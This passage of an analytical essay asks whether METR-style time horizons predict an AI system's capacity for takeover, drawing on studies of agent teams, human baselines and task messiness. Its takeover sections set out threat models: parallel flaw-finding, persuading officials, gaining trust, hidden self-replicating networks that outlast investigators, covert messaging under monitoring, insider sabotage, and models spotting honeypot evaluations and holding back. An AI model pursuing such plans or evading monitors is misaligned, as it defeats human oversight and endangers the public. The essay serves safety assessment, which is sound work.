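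The lidar project that Byrnes described in the discussion of Ngo's post is a harder case. Byrnes spent a month or two working out how to think about a new kind of sensor. By the end, he could immediately list how a weaker laser would affect its performance, even if nobody had asked that before. If a series of people each worked on the sensor for one day, each would have to write down their half-formed concepts in the evening for the next person to learn in the morning. Cotra's best candidate for a true year-long task, a mathematician struggling with a hard conjecture until the breakthrough comes, is similar. It is also close to Ngo's Fermat example, so Cotra and Ngo seem to disagree about the same kind of work.

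One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has proposed measuring a task's difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. For METR's existing tasks, which take up to about 20 hours, this is nearly the same as the time one person would need. For longer projects, the gap could grow quickly. A program that takes one engineer two years might take a team two months, and one that takes an engineer ten years might take a larger team three months. If difficulty for AI follows team time, horizons measured by the time one person needs would start growing much faster once they reached several weeks.

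### Fifty pieces of 20 hours

Consider a project that would take a person 1,000 hours, about half a working year. With a constant hazard, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would complete it in one attempt with a probability of

0.5^(1000/27) ≈ 7 × 10^−12

This is less than one in a hundred billion. Suppose someone divides the project into 50 pieces of 20 hours each. An agent completes each piece with a probability of 0.5^(20/27), or about 60%. The chance that all 50 succeed is that probability raised to the 50th power, which is the same number as before, so dividing the work does not by itself improve the odds.

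A reliable check after each piece changes the result, because agents can then redo the failures. Each piece takes 1.67 attempts on average, and the whole project takes about 84. If a failed attempt takes as much work as a successful one, the project requires 1,670 hours' worth of work instead of 1,000, which is a modest extra expense if agents are cheap to run.

The check has to be very good. The table assumes that it never rejects a good piece but misses some of the bad ones.

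| Bad pieces that the check misses | Chance that all 50 accepted pieces are good |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1% | 72% |
| 2% | 51% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 10% | 4% |
| All (no check) | Less than one in a hundred billion |

A check that catches 98% of failures gives this agent about the same chance of success as an agent with a 1,000-hour horizon and no checks. Going from 27 to 1,000 hours takes a little over five doublings, or 15 to 22 months at METR's two recent growth rates. For work that can be cleanly divided, a good test can therefore help more than a year of progress in time horizons would.

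Retrying doesn't help with a piece that the agent fails every time. If each piece had a 2% chance of being something the agent can never do, the project would have a 64% chance of containing at least one such piece. If it did, someone would have to divide the project differently.

Agents can sometimes replace the check with a vote. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a small OpenAI model to solve Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They made a separate request for every move and collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. They threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these were more often wrong. If the model gets a move right with probability p and the winning answer needs a lead of k votes, the chance of getting all s moves right is

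P = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

With one mistake per thousand answers, the chance of a perfect solution is almost zero if the system accepts the first answer, 35% if it requires a lead of two, and 99.9% if it requires a lead of three. The system made no errors. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so even much longer chains would be feasible.

But Meyerson and colleagues had defined the steps in advance and included the winning strategy in every request, so the experiment shows that agents can carry out a very long plan, not that they can come up with one. Voting also requires answers that match. Two correct versions of a 20-hour program will never be identical, so voting on them still requires a way to check that both work.

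Software projects are a more realistic test. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment at Anthropic in early 2026. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run, producing 100,000 lines of code over two weeks for just under $20,000. While there were hundreds of separate failing tests, each agent could pick a different one. But when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, they got stuck because they all ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's changes.

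Carlini solved this with an existing compiler, GCC. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the result failed, the bug involved the files that the agents' compiler had handled, so different agents could look for different bugs. This better check allowed the agents to divide what had been "one giant task". The division wasn't perfect, because some pairs of files worked separately but failed together. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones, and the agents never managed to build one component that the kernel needs to start on some machines.

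Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks, far less than the time a person would need to write such a compiler. For software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need no new ideas, Redwood Research estimates that horizons are about 20 times as long. An agent can write its own tests for such work and keep improving the program until it passes, so a bad decision rarely ruins the project. In an Epoch AI experiment on this kind of work, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics program without access to its source code. The job took the model 14 hours and cost $251, while a person would need an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. The new program had to reproduce the original's output exactly, including on tests that Epoch AI hid from the model. The model may have seen the original code in training, but AI models also rebuilt several programs that they showed no sign of having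 memorised.

### What teams of agents add

The speed that a team can gain from parallel work has a limit, known in computing as Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work is parallel, n agents can finish at most

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

times as fast as one agent.

| Parallel share of the work | Limit with 5 agents | Limit with any number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.6 times as fast | 10 times |
| 50% | 1.7 times | 2 times |
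| 20% | 1.2 times | 1.25 times |

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, gave teams of up to five agents sets of 20 small programming jobs. When the jobs were assigned in advance, teams gained the most speed on sets whose jobs could be done in parallel. They gained almost none on sets that had to be done in order, where they worked 1.13 times as fast as a single agent but used nearly six times as much text. When agents chose their own jobs, they edited the same files simultaneously or started jobs too early. The median team was then slower than a single agent, and the median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19.

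*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams of agents with single agents on the same total computing budget. A team with a coordinator did 81% better than a single agent at financial analysis, which divides easily. On a planning game in which each step constrains the next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Teams whose members worked independently amplified errors 17-fold, while teams with a coordinator who checked the work amplified them about fourfold. The fixed budget partly explains the poor results, because each team member had less computing power. An AI system with access to a large data centre might not face that restriction.

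A coordinator can also make a team of agents less effective. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran agents for 12 hours on problems that a program could score, such as making code run faster. Putting one agent in charge of a team of ten made the results worse, because the others had to wait for instructions and could share discoveries only through the manager. Ten separate teams of ten did better than one team of 100 on all four problems where the researchers compared them. In large teams, agents tended to copy each other and settle on one solution.

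These findings are compatible if the value of a manager depends on the work. Mieczkowski and colleagues set jobs that depended on each other, so someone had to keep them in order. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, every agent could try the whole problem, and the automatic score already showed which results were worth keeping.

METR measures the horizons of single agents, and these horizons may understate what a team can do. On a problem that involved translating a difficult mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check, the best of 100 separate agents scored 19 out of 100, while the best of ten teams of ten scored 55. Giving a single agent more time helped much less. On one machine learning problem, doubling its session from 6 to 12 hours raised the average score from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents working together for 6 hours, at the same cost, did about 5 points better.

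### The Navier–Stokes proof

The most impressive result from a large team of agents is OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether speeds in a smooth three-dimensional flow can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group had about 10,000 agents and found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost in the millions of dollars.

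This seems at first to support Ngo over Cotra, because agents did in four days the kind of work that seemed most likely to need one person's sustained attention. Part of the work could be done separately. Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours solving a related problem for fluids without viscosity, and OpenAI's staff then gave that result to the agents working on Navier–Stokes.

However, a project can use many agents without dividing the task among them. OpenAI gave different groups different versions of the problem and encouraged them to try different approaches. Some of the 10,000 agents may have written parts of the proof while others followed ideas that led nowhere. If one agent had the decisive idea and worked it out alone, the others mainly raised the chance that some agent would have it, rather than sharing the work of a long project.

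People also did some of the planning, which is the part of a large project that Cotra expects to be hard to divide. They moved agents over from other problems when the related result looked promising, and used OpenAI's coding tool to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

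Two other facts limit what the result shows about short horizons. First, OpenAI used an internal model much more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Nobody has published that model's time horizon, and it might be able to do months of mathematics by itself. Second, OpenAI started the project after hearing a rumour that two famous problems had been solved, and it considers it unlikely, but can't rule out, that data from rival mathematicians' use of its products helped to improve its models. The rumour and any such data could have made the search easier than starting from nothing.

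The case is stronger evidence that checking matters. The agents working on Navier–Stokes exchanged 2.7 million messages, and people would have needed a long time to check the resulting proof by hand. With Lean, checking it took less than a day. There is no equivalent check for a month of business strategy or diplomacy, so the same 10,000 agents might produce thousands of plans with no reliable way to choose between them.

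### Serial and parallel parts of a takeover

Finding software flaws is probably the easiest part of a takeover to divide. Different agents can search different programs, and checking is simple because an attack either gets into the system or doesn't. In one of Wang and colleagues' problems, agents attacked a web browser with a known flaw and were scored from 0 to 16. Single agents averaged 3.75 and teams of ten averaged 5.4. These scores are low and come from a small open model, but they suggest that safety tests of single agents could underestimate the danger.

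Persuasion can also be done in parallel, since copies of a system can talk to a million people at once. But its success is much harder to check, because someone may agree to help and then do nothing. A failed attempt may also lead that person to report the conversation, and then the system can't try again as it could with a piece of software.

Building trust takes time, and adding more agents doesn't shorten it. An official who would give an AI system more authority after six months of good work won't do so after a week just because 50 copies are working. But building trust doesn't necessarily require a long horizon, because each day's work may be an ordinary short task, and a new copy can read the record of earlier work. Waiting for an event, such as an election or the delivery of new computers, requires an even shorter horizon.

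Serial work can give defenders less time than waiting does, because agents may work faster than people but can't shorten the wait. Suppose a plan contains 9,000 hours of parallel work and 1,000 hours of serial work. The serial work would take a person about half a year, and adding more agents wouldn't shorten it. But agents that work five times as fast as people and never stop would finish it in just over eight days. If the plan also required waiting six months to gain an official's trust, the agents' speed wouldn't reduce that time.

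Tasks that require adapting to opponents are harder to divide. Each move depends on how the defenders responded to the last one, and the system can see only part of what they know. If they change the passwords after a failed move, it can't retry under the same conditions. In the replication example, if the risk of failure is constant over time, an agent with a 27-hour horizon has about a 13% chance of building the 80-hour hidden network in one attempt. If it could divide the work into four equal pieces and check each one, it would need about seven attempts at individual pieces in total. But although it could test whether the copies restart after a shutdown, it couldn't test whether they would survive a search by investigators who try something the tests left out.

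Dividing a covert plan also creates more evidence, because the agents have to tell each other what they have done and what comes next. The Navier–Stokes agents could send their millions of messages openly. Agents plotting inside a company that monitors its systems would have to hide their messages or send far fewer. With fewer messages, they would be more likely to duplicate or undo each other's work.

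## Whose working time sets the length of a task

The 80 hours for building the hidden network is the time a skilled engineer would need. Someone who has run such networks for years might do it in ten, and an average programmer might never manage it. For most tasks, the time needed depends this much on who does the work, so a horizon of 12 or 27 hours is only informative if we know whose working time it measures.

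### The people METR times

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity who have about five years of relevant experience on average. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities, but they know nothing about the project they are given. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours. An expert doing similar work in their normal job would probably need less time.

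These people work in the same computing environment as the AI agents, and METR records their screens and voices to prevent cheating. Kwa and colleagues paid bonuses for finishing a task and for being faster than others. They also watched 50 of the recordings to see how people spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Although the tasks require little background, people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they had once known, such as how to forward a network port.

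Reading instructions and remembering commands are easy for a language model, so the length of a short task partly reflects work that isn't hard for AI. This might help explain why Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes.

The measured length of a task depends on who is timed. One of METR's researchers notes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the people METR hired. The choice of average matters less, since using the ordinary average of the successful times instead of the geometric mean would make the results about 25% longer.

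METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known. When ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in these times, the confidence intervals of the horizons widened by only 14%. Random errors partly cancel out across many tasks, but the error from hiring people who are all unusually fast or slow does not. ErnestScribbler calculated that if this error were as large as the typical spread between people, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours would become 5 or 28 hours, but the doubling time would change little.

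Counting failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%. This matters most for long tasks, because METR paid people for at most eight hours per task. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives the example of one task that takes people anywhere from 1 to 10 hours and another that takes 1 to 100. If METR has times from successful attempts at both, the tasks will appear about equally long, since only people who finish early produce a time.

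The contributor also didn't trust METR's estimates for their own task, which put the easy version at 18 hours and the hard one at 10. Most of the longer tasks rely on such estimates. Tom Cunningham, who works at METR, has pointed out that if these estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

### Newcomers and maintainers

Kwa and colleagues also compared newcomers with insiders on real work. They took five issues from one of METR's internal software projects and split one in two, making six. The project's maintainers fixed all six, and outside contractors attempted four.

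| Job | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a step that fails because a file is missing | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min |
| Another five-minute fix | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min |
| Add simple comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 88 min |
| Correct the weighting in a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 6 | 93 min |

Kwa and colleagues summarise this by saying that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. That range comes from only four jobs, and in the last one the contractor's solution still needed changes before the maintainers could use it.

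The researchers then gave the issues to three AI models, whose results fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. The best of the three, o1, had a horizon of 39 minutes, so it should have found a five-minute job fairly easy. But none of the models managed to add the comments to the ten files in about 30 runs. Unlike the contractors, who had to ask questions like "what is bootstrapping again?", the models knew the tools, but they had trouble with the larger context of the project.

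If the same ratios applied to longer work, a system with a 12-hour horizon measured by newcomers' working time would have a horizon of between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours measured by insiders' time. That range is probably too low. The ratios in the table vary a lot, but the extra time contractors took is similar in all four jobs, at 64 to 93 minutes, as we would expect if they spent a bit over an hour learning the project and then worked at nearly a maintainer's speed. If that learning always took 80 minutes, a job that takes a maintainer eight hours would take a contractor only 17% longer.

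Four jobs are too few to establish this, and larger projects surely take longer to learn. Junior engineers often need weeks at a company before they contribute much. But METR's check of SWE-bench, the collection of programming problems on which horizons doubled unusually fast, shows a similar pattern. The people who labelled the problems estimated how long each would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR's contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four problems labelled as taking under 15 minutes. On two problems labelled as taking one to four hours, their times of two to three hours matched the labels.

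If newcomers lose a roughly fixed amount of time, measuring tasks in insiders' hours would change the growth rate as well as the level. Short tasks would shrink by a much larger proportion than long ones, so progress would look faster, as it did on SWE-bench. ErnestScribbler's finding that doubling times are robust doesn't cover this case, because the error would depend on task length.

The difference between newcomers and insiders could also matter less as horizons grow. Kwa and colleagues chose one month as a milestone partly because new employees begin to complete their training and become useful around then. A system that can do a month of work might spend the first weeks learning about a company and then work as an insider.

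### Comparing AI with people who fail

METR's 50% horizon is the task length at which AI succeeds half the time, whether or not people do. When Kwa and colleagues applied the same method to the people they had timed, they got a human horizon of about 1.5 hours. They had expected about eight hours, because that was how long people could work on a task for pay. They think 1.5 hours is too low, partly because their payment scheme encouraged people to guess or give up early when they could expect to earn more on another task.

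*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that the human success rate, even when estimated from imperfect data, is a better standard than a fixed 50%. An AI system's time horizon would then be the task length at which its success rate falls to the human rate. On this measure, the post predicted that AI would reach human-level horizons in roughly 2026 or 2027, with substantial uncertainty.

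The results are extremely sensitive to how hard people tried. Measured against METR's own data, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or about 3.7 million working years. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* gives a horizon of 35.9 minutes on the assumption that well-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks. The measure depends on where two falling curves cross, and if they are almost parallel, a small change in one can move the crossing point a long way.

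So neither figure is much use as a length. At most, they suggest that Opus 4.5 had roughly caught up with the people METR timed, under METR's timing conditions. Stronger evidence for this kind of comparison came in November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues reported that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. This result doesn't require converting AI performance into hours, but it still depends on who those people were.

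### The years behind a one-second answer

People also differ in what they learned before anyone timed them. In the discussion under *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Byrnes pointed out that the physicist Edward Witten could give one-second answers to questions about string theory that were far beyond the AI systems of 2023. A chess grandmaster who looked at the board for one second could easily beat GPT-4. On Ngo's scale, these are one-second tasks, although the experts needed many years to learn to do them that well.

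Byrnes suggested that the human in the comparison should start out knowing only things that appear several times on the internet. He also suggested asking how much training the task would require for someone who had read the entire internet, an idea he adapted from Cal Newport's book *Deep Work*. Ngo objected that a recent graduate needs no training to finish a long video game or spend a month planning an event, but AI could do neither at the time.

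Byrnes's lidar sensor was a harder case, because his instant answers about it came from a month or two of study. Ngo replied that the framework already covers this if the task includes the learning, so doing a month of original lidar research would require a 1-month AGI. But he thought it was unfair to test an AI only on the questions that one expert had been studying, since GPT-4 would probably know many things about lidar that the expert didn't.

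Byrnes answered that choosing what to study is itself an important ability, since people who want to make money, do science "or take over the world" can look for a promising area and explore it. Ngo asked why an AI couldn't pose a question that no human could answer in one second, such as a complicated mathematics problem. Byrnes considered this cheating, because people could solve the problem with more time, whereas GPT-4 probably couldn't answer Witten's question in 1,000 years. Ngo disagreed because his framework limits only the humans' time.

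Ngo's rule seems right for measuring dangerous tasks, provided it counts only the learning the AI still has to do. A model that has read the manuals for a common operating system and published reports of its flaws doesn't need to repeat a hacker's education, so the hacker's working hours are a reasonable measure of the attack's length. If the target is a company's unpublished internal software, the task also includes the time needed to understand that software, just as the lidar research includes the month of puzzling.

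However, Byrnes's point about choice makes the rule less reassuring. A misaligned system can look for a company whose software it already understands, unless its plan depends on one particular victim.

### Which person to time for which threat

The horizon and the critical duration must be measured in the working hours of the same kind of person. Suppose that sabotaging a program takes its maintainer one hour and a newcomer ten. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 newcomer hours, and its success curve had a steepness of about 0.6. Comparing the 12 hours with the maintainer's one hour would give it an 82% chance of success, but the correct comparison, with the newcomer's ten hours, gives 53%.

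The person should also know about as much as the AI would know in the scenario. This leads to different choices for different threats:

| Threat | Whose time to use | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into an outside organisation | The best attackers, new to the target | Ordinary professionals may never get in, which would leave the task without a length |
| Sabotage or theft inside an AI company | An employee who knows the systems | The company may give its agents the same code, documents and records |
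| Surviving a search | Attackers working against real defenders | The length depends on how good the defenders are |
| Deceiving an evaluator | Someone who knows how the evaluations work | A lie takes minutes, but making it convincing requires that knowledge |
| Replacing people at work | Experienced staff, or new hires for vacant jobs | Employers would compare AI with the people they could employ instead |
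| Seizing power | No suitable person | Nobody can run the test |

Another reason to use the best attackers' times for break-ins is that the shortest credible time is the cautious choice when an assessor wants to show that a system can't do something. METR's professionals might need 200 hours for an attack that a top specialist could complete in 30. Comparing a 27-hour horizon with the 200 hours would suggest a wide safety margin, but the professionals may take longer mostly because they lack specialist training, which a model may already have. Comparing METR's horizon with the specialist's 30 hours mixes professionals' hours with specialists' hours, but this error makes the system look more dangerous than it is.

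Inside a company, whose working time to use depends on what the agent has access to. An agent that starts each job with no memory and a few files is closer to METR's contractors than to a maintainer. After months of work, an agent with detailed notes may be much closer to the maintainer, and measuring tasks in newcomers' hours would then overstate how hard sabotage is for it. The METR researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misaligned model is about the nearest thing to a human baseline for this threat, since that person was new to the company but had access to its systems, much like a newly deployed agent.

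Even a perfect human baseline wouldn't show whether an AI system could survive a search, because that depends on whether the system can replace copies faster than investigators delete them. If investigators find and delete a copy every ten hours, an AI that makes a replacement in two hours could keep going, even if the same work would take a person 20 hours. Researchers would also need to time the investigators, preferably while they use the AI tools they would have in a real investigation.

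Security firms can legally time their staff as they break into a client's network, because the client has agreed to it. But nobody could ethically ask people to manipulate real officials into giving up power, or release a self-spreading program to see how long it survives. Past coups provide some durations, but groups carried them out, usually with help from inside the army or the government, so those durations are weak evidence of how long the work would take one outsider. Some steps have no human version, because a person can't run on 1,000 servers or make plans with exact copies of themselves.

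Researchers can time people on a harmless substitute, such as keeping a website running while a hired team tries to take it down. This would cover the technical work but not the fear of prison, which might make a human criminal slower and more careful. Researchers can also ask experts to estimate the length of each step, but these estimates can contain errors, such as 18 hours for an easy task and 10 for its harder version. For some steps, it may be better to test the AI directly instead of using human hours, as the UK institute did with RepliBench.

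## Messy tasks, unclear goals and slow feedback

Even if we time the right person, the length of a task doesn't capture the conditions they work under. Converting a set of data files might take a skilled person a day, and so might keeping a website online while a hired team attacks it. The person converting files can run a script, check the output and try again. The person defending the website faces people who respond to every move, and may not find out until evening that a decision made in the morning was a mistake. Kwa and colleagues call such features of real work "messiness", and they tested how much it lowers AI agents' performance.

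### Sixteen sources of messiness

Two contractors and a researcher checked each HCAST and RE-Bench task for 16 factors. A task's messiness score is the number of factors it has. Ten of them concern the goal, the feedback or the surroundings:

| Factor | What it means, or an example |
|---|---|
| Limited resource | The agent has only a few guesses, and wrong ones count against it |
| Irreversible mistakes | A weaker practitioner would have a chance of more than 20% of permanently lowering their score in the first half of the work |
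| Changing environment | Conditions change even if the agent does nothing |
| Unclear causes | A computer system slows down, and the agent can't easily tell whether its own change was responsible |
| Unstated requirements | The task is to train a good small language model, and one that takes a minute per word would be useless |
| Unclear scoring | The agent must trade off two qualities without knowing how much each counts |
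| Opponents | Other agents or programs exploit the agent's weaknesses |
| No ready-made check | The agent has to work out for itself whether its answer is right |
| Real-time coordination | The agent has to manage several processes at once |
| Novelty | An unusual constraint makes the task much harder than routine work |

The other six are whether the task comes from real life without simplification, whether the agent would struggle to return to the starting point, whether scoring needs human judgment, and whether the agent has to seek out new information, modify its own tools or improve its own general abilities.

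METR's tasks had an average messiness score of 3.2, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. After they allowed for task length, each extra point of messiness lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation in success that task length did not explain.

Agents had particular trouble without clear feedback. Two of the tasks that were hardest relative to their length required the agent to identify a hidden mathematical function that it had to test sparingly. Agents also tended not to look for information they needed. In one task, they guessed an unfamiliar program's commands and didn't read the manual, which was on the same computer, until they got an error.

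These results may exaggerate the effect of messiness, because the researchers picked factors they expected to trouble the models of the time. Changes that make a task messier for a person can also make it easier for an AI. In one experiment, the researchers took a task of finding a fact in a folder of documents, gave the files meaningless names and made the question vaguer. People needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original question mentioned the "AR report", so o1 often searched for exactly those words, found nothing because the document was called the "ARA report", and guessed. The vaguer question led it to search more widely.

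### Which half should have been the headline

Kwa and colleagues also compared the messier half of their tasks with the cleaner half. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin points out that no model passed more than 30% of the messier half. The researchers had described messiness as a way to capture differences between their tasks and hard real-world ones. Witkin therefore thinks there is a strong case for treating performance on the messier half as the main result, and says the study would not have had the same impact if METR had publicised the graph of that performance instead.

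The usual reply is that the trend in AI performance matters more than its level, and performance improved at similar rates on the messier and less messy halves of the tasks. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates had risen by 40 percentage points in each half since January 2023. The researchers found no plateau in the messier half.

Witkin is right that the messier half is closer to real work, but the 30% figure doesn't isolate the effect of messiness. Messier tasks also tended to be longer, so models would have done worse on them anyway. The figure is also old. By the end of 2025, the best models were passing most of the original tasks, so they could probably pass more than 30% of the messier ones too.

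The reply has its own weakness, because the "messier" half of the tasks wasn't very messy. No task scored above 8, so similar trends in the two halves can't show how fast AI is improving at work that would score 12. Kwa and colleagues say that their checks could detect only large differences in trend, and that progress might be meaningfully slower on the tasks needed to automate a software engineer's job.

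Witkin also doubts the trend itself. About a third of the tasks in the full HCAST collection have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. Witkin traced 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in METR's study and found that 11 had public solutions and another ten had publicly available tasks. METR paid people $50 to $100 an hour to do the tasks, with a speed bonus only for the fastest, so Witkin thinks most had a financial reason to work slowly. Specialists might have finished the long tasks much faster and the short ones in about the same time, which would make growth look slower.

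METR's comparison of contractors with maintainers provides limited evidence on that last point. It suggests that timing insiders would reduce the measured lengths of short tasks most, which would make growth look faster. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis also supported the doubling time, although it left one possible bias untested. Witkin's criticisms therefore weaken the horizon estimates more than the estimated growth rate.

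### Passing the tests and passing review

METR's automatic scoring can miss a lot of what makes work usable. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. Its code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but none of the work METR reviewed was ready for the projects to accept. Typical problems were missing tests, poor documentation and code that didn't follow the projects' conventions.

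METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests. METR doesn't treat this as a fundamental limit on the agents' abilities, because they couldn't revise their work in response to comments, as a human contributor would.

How much this gap protects people depends on who has to accept the work. A program that steals passwords doesn't need to be documented or easy to maintain, so an automatic test of whether it works is close to the right standard. But an agent trying to slip a hidden flaw into a company's software may have to get it past a reviewer, who would stop the sabotage even by rejecting the change for bad style.

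Developers' training methods may keep automatic scores ahead of real performance. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many tasks and developers reward its successes, which is easiest when a program can check the results. Any automatically scored test can serve as training material. METR says that to avoid overestimating real-world performance, it would have to make tasks more realistic than those AI companies use for training, which is hard. The speed-up Epoch AI found was concentrated in programming and mathematics. It did not appear on WeirdML V2, a test whose setup hasn't been a focus of recent reinforcement learning, but Epoch AI had little early data for that test and could have missed a change.

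Even the link between length and difficulty may be weak on some real work. METR notes that OpenAI found no correlation between the price of a job and models' success at it on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs. Price should be a reasonable proxy for the hours a job takes, and the METR researcher who discusses the result can't explain it.

### Tasks that call for judgment

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that require judgment. Models did worse than people at one of these tasks, scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*.

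METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but according to the same article, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if a design can meet METR's bar without being one that its staff would use. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

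Choosing what to work on is a purer test of judgment. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement was 53% before the discussions and 68% afterwards, counting only judgments in which researchers had strong confidence. Estimated human agreement was 77% on the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points.

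The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so this result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, although they were among the leading models on general tests of agents. The researchers had clear preferences on these pairs, so the models weren't failing only on questions that divide experts.

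Fable 5 did much worse when both proposals answered the same research question. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it was right on only about 4 of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, on these same-question pairs, models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question. If that explains the errors, better instructions or training might remove them. Baig and colleagues think that future models could do as well as people.

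TASTE measures agreement with researchers, who might be wrong about which proposals would succeed. Checking their judgments would require carrying out the proposals, which could take months. Developers face the same delay if they want to train models to choose better.

Models show a similar weakness in everyday work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants.

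Difficulty guessing what someone else would count as success may matter less for takeover, because a misaligned system pursuing its own aims has to do this only when it is pretending to be helpful. It would still need the kind of judgment that TASTE tests, since it would have to choose between plans long before seeing their results.

### How messy a takeover would be

An attempt to seize power would plausibly have at least 11 of the 16 factors. It would be a real and novel situation that changes by itself, with opponents who exploit mistakes. The system would have to gather information, coordinate many activities at once and work with limited resources, such as access that the company could withdraw. It could not start over or undo its worst mistakes. It would have no reliable way to check its progress, and it often could not tell whether its own actions had caused a change. For example,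 if the company suddenly replaced all its passwords, the system might not know whether it had set off an alarm or the change was routine.

METR's figures allow a rough calculation of how much messiness would shorten a time horizon. For a task at the 50% horizon, one extra point of messiness would lower the success rate from 50% to about 42%. On METR's curves, making the task 1.4 times as long (if β is 1) or 1.7 times as long (if β is 0.6) has the same effect. A task with 11 messiness factors is 7.8 points above METR's average, which is equivalent to making a task of average messiness 13 to 70 times as long. A system with a 27-hour horizon on ordinary test tasks would then have a horizon of between 23 minutes and 2 hours on tasks this messy.

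The calculation assumes that messiness hurts later models' performance as much as it hurt that of early 2025 models, and that the effect stays linear beyond the range of scores METR observed. It also weights every factor equally, though the presence of opponents should probably count for more. METR's original tasks involved no interaction with other agents, except for a few in which the agent wrote code that had to withstand an adversary.

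When a task involves an opponent, its difficulty depends on the opponent's strength as well as the task's length. A game of chess might take two hours against either a beginner or a world champion, but beating the champion is far harder. Chess ratings therefore measure players against each other. In the standard system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about ten times as much as that opponent over many games. A comparable scale for AI takeover would measure how strong a defence a system can beat, as well as how long the work would take a person. The scale would also have to change over time, because defenders can use better AI too.

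Such a scale would be hard to build because testers would need skilled defenders who respond in real time and a test that the model believes is real. METR's *Notes* describe a November 2026 study of 19 alignment evaluations and 36 capability evaluations, in which recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. Often the environment looked fake, or the task looked like a honeypot (a deliberate temptation to misbehave). A model that recognises a staged takeover might hold back, and its low score would then be weak evidence of what it could do.

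### Clean steps towards a messy goal

On one reading of this evidence, measured horizons greatly overstate the danger. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) supports this reading because it found that the AI companies' agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and modelling adversaries than at engineering work that was easy to check. Takeover depends heavily on these weaker skills, and developers can't easily train them by rewarding success, because there is no large set of past takeovers with known outcomes for a model to practise on.

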